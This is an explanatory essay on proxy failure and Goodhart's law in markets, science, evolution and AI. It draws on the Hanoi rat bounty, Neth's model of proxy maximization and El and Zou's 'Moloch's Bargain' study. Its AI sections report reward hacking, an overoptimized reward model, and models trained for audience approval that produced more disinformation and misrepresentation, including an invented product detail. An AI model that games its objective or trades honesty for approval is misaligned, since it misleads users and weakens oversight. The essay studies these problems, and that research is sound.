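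Some economists deny that there is a gap to explain. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that addicts' behaviour reflects their preferences. John and colleagues observe that this rules out the problem by assumption. *Nudging in an Evolving Marketplace* argues instead that markets steer people towards mutually beneficial outcomes, because firms that fail to satisfy consumers' preferences risk being driven out. This is persuasive for products that customers can judge after using them, since a disappointing restaurant loses its customers. But people return to an addictive product whether or not they are glad they bought it, and many smokers pay for help to stop.

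John and colleagues agree with Sacco and applaud his programme, but they note that it offers little detail on how to prevent the harm and admit that their own article doesn't either. Braganza has since taken up the wider economic question in *Nudging society to consume* (2025), an article on the aggregate consequences of nudges towards consumption.

Addictive products are good evidence that profit and welfare can diverge. They are weaker evidence that competition causes this divergence, because a monopolist would also profit from addicted customers.

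### What weeds out a bad measure

Firms use proxies internally too. Suppose a company pays its sales staff by the number of contracts they sign, and they start signing up customers who never pay. If the company doesn't change the scheme, it loses money and may go bankrupt. John and colleagues generalize that selection acting on whoever sets a measure limits how far the measure can diverge from its goal. But there is no larger market that could bankrupt a whole market or an academic system. Watve adds that managers can check internal measures against profit, whereas the organizations that oversee science have no objective view of its progress.

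Bankruptcy is a check on firms only to the extent that profit reflects benefit to customers. It eliminates contracts that nobody pays for, but not profitable contracts that harm the customer.

Competition between whole systems seems to provide only a limited correction in science. Journals compete largely for prestige, and prestigious journals still publish studies with small samples, which suggests that this competition does little for reliability. Funders can reward careful work, but the researchers they support still need jobs at universities that count publications. Drug companies have a stronger incentive to find out whether a result is true, because they lose money when they build on a false one. Their replication attempts exposed some of the worst results, but these companies don't appoint professors, so they have little influence on which research practices spread.

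Clinical trials look more promising. A study of 136,212 trials found that their statistical power increased between 1975 and 2014. One plausible reason is that regulators can refuse to approve a drug no matter how well its developers have published.

Selection between countries is weak because countries are few, change slowly and copy one another. A country with unreliable science can use findings from abroad, and one that burns coal shares the damage with everybody else, so neither suffers all the harm from its poor proxy. Selection can still eliminate a whole system. The planned economies of Eastern Europe, whose factories often met output quotas with goods that nobody wanted, collapsed partly because they had fallen so far behind the West. But such selection takes decades, and it favours wealth and power, which are themselves only proxies for welfare.

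Societies can also deliberately change the rules by which markets select firms. John and colleagues stress that these rules are almost entirely socially constructed, so a legislature can tax emissions or restrict addictive products without waiting for a rival system to outcompete the current one.

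## The parallel with AI systems that optimize a flawed objective

Designers of AI systems, like the people who run universities, can't write down everything they want. So the designers give the system an objective function, which turns each outcome into a single number, and the system tries to make that number as large as possible. With chatbots, the number often comes from a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. Braganza regards such a number as a proxy. Competitive pressure in an institution then corresponds to optimization pressure in an AI system, which is how strongly the system searches for high scores.

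### Three shared problems

Braganza takes three problems from a 2016 AI safety paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues and finds a counterpart to each in institutions.

| Problem | In an AI system | In an institution |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | A program playing a boat-racing game circles to collect points and never finishes the race | A laboratory runs many small studies to publish more |
| Negative side effects | A cleaning robot knocks over a vase that its objective function leaves out | A profitable factory pollutes a river |
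| Scalable oversight | People can check only a small share of the system's outputs | A journal can afford only a few reviewers per manuscript |

Braganza's simulation covers only reward hacking. Modeling side effects would require more axes, at right angles to those for the proxy and the goal. Cost limits oversight. For example, a journal could have every experiment replicated before publication, but only at great expense.

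Braganza hopes that AI research will help explain institutions. Researchers can train the same AI system twice with different objectives and compare the results, but they can't repeat a country's scientific research with different hiring rules.

Braganza also warns against using AI to optimize the proxies that institutions already use. AI would pursue them more powerfully than people do, and it may lack the moral constraints and intuitive grasp of the goal that restrain people. He expects AI systems to choose unethical strategies more often than humans would if people who understand the goal don't supervise them, perhaps without anyone noticing.

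When an optimizer works only for the proxy, the effect of extra power depends on the goal angle. A stronger optimizer serves the goal better if the angle is below 90° and harms it more if the angle is above 90°.

### The rats of Hanoi

John and colleagues, who include Braganza, extend the argument to brains, embryos and algorithms. They open with Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials who feared the plague paid rat catchers for every dead rat. The catchers delivered more and more corpses, but the number of rats underground seemed unchanged. When the corpses became a nuisance, the officials instead offered all residents one cent per tail. Thousands of tails arrived, but people then began to see live rats without tails, which the catchers had perhaps spared so that they would breed. Some residents farmed rats for the bounty. When the officials ended the programme, the farmers released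 their rats and the population surged.

John and colleagues describe such cases as a regulator pursuing a goal by rewarding or selecting agents according to a proxy. In Hanoi the regulator was the colonial government, the agents were the residents, and tails were the proxy for a smaller rat population. They use these terms very broadly. In an AI system, the agents can be the strategies the system considers, and the regulator is the system's own architecture.

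John and colleagues argue that pressure towards proxy failure arises when two conditions hold together. Feedback must depend on the proxy, so that agents gain or lose by it, and there must be many causal routes to the proxy, some of which bypass the goal. For example, when there was a bounty on rat tails, people could get tails by killing rats, which reduced the number of rats, or by farming them, which increased it. John and colleagues acknowledge that more rigorous testing is still needed of the idea that such routes multiply with complexity.

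A proxy can be gamed without anyone intending to cheat. In early pregnancy, a mother's body originally relied on a hormone as a sign that the embryo was viable. Embryos evolved a mimic of the hormone, mothers' bodies came to require more of it, and embryos now produce enormous amounts. Random variation and selection will sooner or later find an easy way to produce the proxy if one exists. Rewards also steer the search towards situations in which nobody has checked the proxy. In Hanoi, for example, officials had no reason to worry about rat farms until their rewards made rat farming profitable.

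Several things can limit the divergence. A scheme may collapse, as Hanoi's did. Some proxies are so closely tied to the goal that nobody can fake them. Where only rank matters, everyone's scores may inflate together without making the ranking wrong. Selection can remove regulators that rely on bad proxies, as it does with firms. Regulators can also raise their requirements or add new ones, although agents may find ways around those too. John and colleagues call this arms race a "proxy treadmill", and it can be hard to leave. When Princeton tried to stop grade inflation on its own, no other university followed, students ranked Princeton lower, and it gave up the policy.

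Sometimes people welcome the divergence. Sweetness evolved as a sign of nourishing food, and people choose artificial sweeteners because they break that link.

In a commentary published with John and colleagues' article, the psychologist Bruce Burns argues that the bounty might have worked reasonably well if residents had wanted to get rid of the rats as much as officials did. He concludes that the way to fix a failing proxy may be to align people's goals rather than find a better measure. This fits Braganza's model, in which caring about the goal limits the drift.

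Another commentator, José-Miguel Fernández-Dols, thinks the goal was at fault, because French sewers in a tropical climate were a perfect home for rats and no bounty could have succeeded. That may explain why the rats survived, but not the rat farms, which existed only because officials paid for tails.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimization can destroy the statistical link between a proxy and its goal. The paper doesn't discuss Braganza's 2022 model, so the last column is an interpretation.

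| Kind | What breaks the link | In the 2022 model? |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores partly reflect the gap between proxy and goal | Yes |
| Extremal | Selection moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds | Yes, in a mild form |
| Causal | The regulator's own intervention changes the relationship | No |
| Adversarial | Agents with other goals act on the relationship | When agents choose their practices |

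The regressional effect appears immediately, because some of Braganza's winners are talented and others merely aim close to the proxy. Winners pass on their practices, so the gap between proxy and goal accumulates from one round to the next, which it would not do if it were random noise.

This accumulation produces the extremal effect because, once practices have drifted, the correlation between proxy and goal in the starting population is a poor guide. The effect is mild because the geometry stays the same, so someone who knew the goal angle could have predicted the change.

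Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the causal kind with windmills. Someone who builds many windmills where the wind is strong may slow the wind and invalidate the measurements used to choose the site. Nobody in Braganza's model intervenes in this way.

The adversarial kind includes cases where an incentive adds the proxy to what the agents already wanted. Braganza's agents fit this description, although "adversarial" is a harsh word for them because they care about the goal. When they can choose their practices, they voluntarily shift partly towards the proxy.

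Manheim and Garrabrant link Campbell's law most closely to this adversarial kind, but practices in Braganza's basic simulation get worse without anyone choosing to corrupt them.

### When maximizing a proxy does harm

A proxy can stop correlating with its goal without leading to a bad outcome. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth examines when maximizing a proxy makes things worse, using a model that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published in 2020.

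In the model, the state of the world consists of several features, such as happiness and beauty. Each has a minimum value, and limited resources prevent anyone from maximizing them all. True utility can depend on every feature, but the proxy depends on only some. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if an optimizer maximizes the proxy, every feature the proxy leaves out ends up at its minimum. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, the optimizer could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy further.

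Neth gives an example in which happiness x and beauty y count equally, so true utility is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources impose the limit

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best state has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. An optimizer that measures only happiness ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. Whether this is harmful depends on the starting state. The middle row below adds a step to Neth's example by assuming that the optimizer uses up spare resources before it reduces beauty.

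| True utility | Starting with 2 of each | Starting with 3 of each |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 6 |
| When spare resources run out | 6 | 6.6 |
| When the proxy is at its maximum | 4.25 | 4.25 |

In both cases, true utility rises and then falls. The world that started with 3 of each ends up worse off than if nobody had optimized anything. The poorer world ends up slightly better off, but it would have gained far more if the optimization had stopped early.

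Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed a mathematical condition, compactness, under which optimization eventually becomes harmful. Neth finds it too weak, because it guarantees harm only if the neglected features can fall far enough, and too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes two conditions instead.

Under "Minimal Balance", every best possible state keeps at least one unmeasured feature above its minimum. Maximizing the proxy then misses the best outcome, but it may still improve on the current state. Under "Actual Balance", some unmeasured feature is currently above its minimum, and any feasible state in which it falls to its minimum is worse than the current one. Maximizing the proxy then ends in a worse state than doing nothing. In the example, the world with 3 of each meets Actual Balance, but the world with 2 of each does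 not.

Maximizing a proxy can also be harmless. Suppose true utility is x + 2y, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y. Spending the whole budget on y gives a true utility of 10, the highest possible. A proxy can safely leave out a good that is worth giving up entirely to get more of what the proxy measures.

These results describe where optimization ends, but not how soon harm begins. There is evidence that harm can begin within an ordinary experiment. In a 2023 study that Neth cites, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one language model in place of human judges and trained others to predict its ratings. As they optimized answers for the predicted rating, the first model's actual rating rose at first and then fell.

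Neth's most practical suggestion is to stop when true utility starts to fall, build a better proxy and begin again. This requires someone to notice the fall, which is difficult when the neglected features are hard to measure. Using several proxies can help. Heather Browning and Walter Veit recommend this for measuring animal welfare, where scientists long relied on signs of stress and overlooked positive experiences. But Neth points out that even a set of proxies can miss something important.

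### One optimizer and many rivals

Neither Gao's experiment nor Neth's model includes rivals, so a proxy can fail without competition between people or firms. The framework of John and colleagues covers such cases by treating strategies inside a single system as the competitors. This works for selection, because a search that keeps high-scoring strategies resembles a profession that keeps high-scoring researchers.

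The parallel works less well for Braganza's results about competition. He infers from AI research that there is an ideal optimization pressure, which depends on the quality of the proxy. His simulation also has a best level of competition, but largely because agents who fall behind give up, and the strategies an AI system considers don't get discouraged. In Neth's example, stopping early is best because further optimization comes at the expense of beauty. Evidence for limiting optimization in AI systems is therefore not evidence for limiting competition, or vice versa.

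Lock-in doesn't apply to a single AI system either. A developer who discovers a flaw in an objective can correct the objective and retrain the system, whereas a scientist who abandons her field's bad habits may lose her job to colleagues who keep them. The parallel does hold if developers compete, because a firm that corrects its objective may lose customers to firms that don't.

### Whether an AI system can have the brake

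In Braganza's basic model, intrinsic motivation stops the drift only through its effect on agents' effort. A training algorithm optimizes equally hard whatever its objective, so it lacks this restraint. Values could still restrain an AI system by affecting which strategies it chooses. This resembles the version of the model in which agents choose their own practices, where intrinsic motivation was about twice as effective.

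Braganza, writing before ChatGPT, doubted that AI would understand human goals, but language models now usually understand what people want from them. His doubt about moral constraints is harder to dismiss, since a system can understand a goal without giving it any weight.

Developers try to supply that weight through training. People bring a conscience to their jobs, but developers have to instil values in a system, and they can reward only the honesty they can detect. Detected honesty is therefore another proxy for the values that are supposed to protect against proxies. If developers then keep whichever version of a system scores best on a commercial measure, they may select against those values.

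### Competing for an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when language models learn to win approval. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote competing messages, and GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people who chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message the majority preferred. In a second method, "text feedback", they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of the messages.

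They compared each trained model with its original version on new material and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The results for text feedback include the following.

| Task and model | Contests won against the original | Type of harmful content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
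| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased in both models, even though El and Zou had explicitly told them to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description had not mentioned silicone. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

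The experiment supports the claim that optimizing for approval can erode honesty, and that an instruction to be honest only weakly prevents this. It doesn't test a model whose developers have trained it to value honesty in this kind of work. The pattern has exceptions. Llama's social media posts became more popular and contained less disinformation, so approval and accuracy sometimes increase together. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but won barely more than half their contests. Perhaps the training itself reduced Qwen's accuracy, regardless of which pitches the audience preferred. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would help test this.

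The experiment also differs from a market of competing AI systems, because the competing messages in training came from the same model and no system lost its place to a rival. El and Zou trained each model for only one pass through the data, so the results can't show whether honesty would keep declining or settle at some level, as practices do in Braganza's simulation. A much closer test of his theory would repeat the contest over many generations, with some models trained to value honesty and others not.
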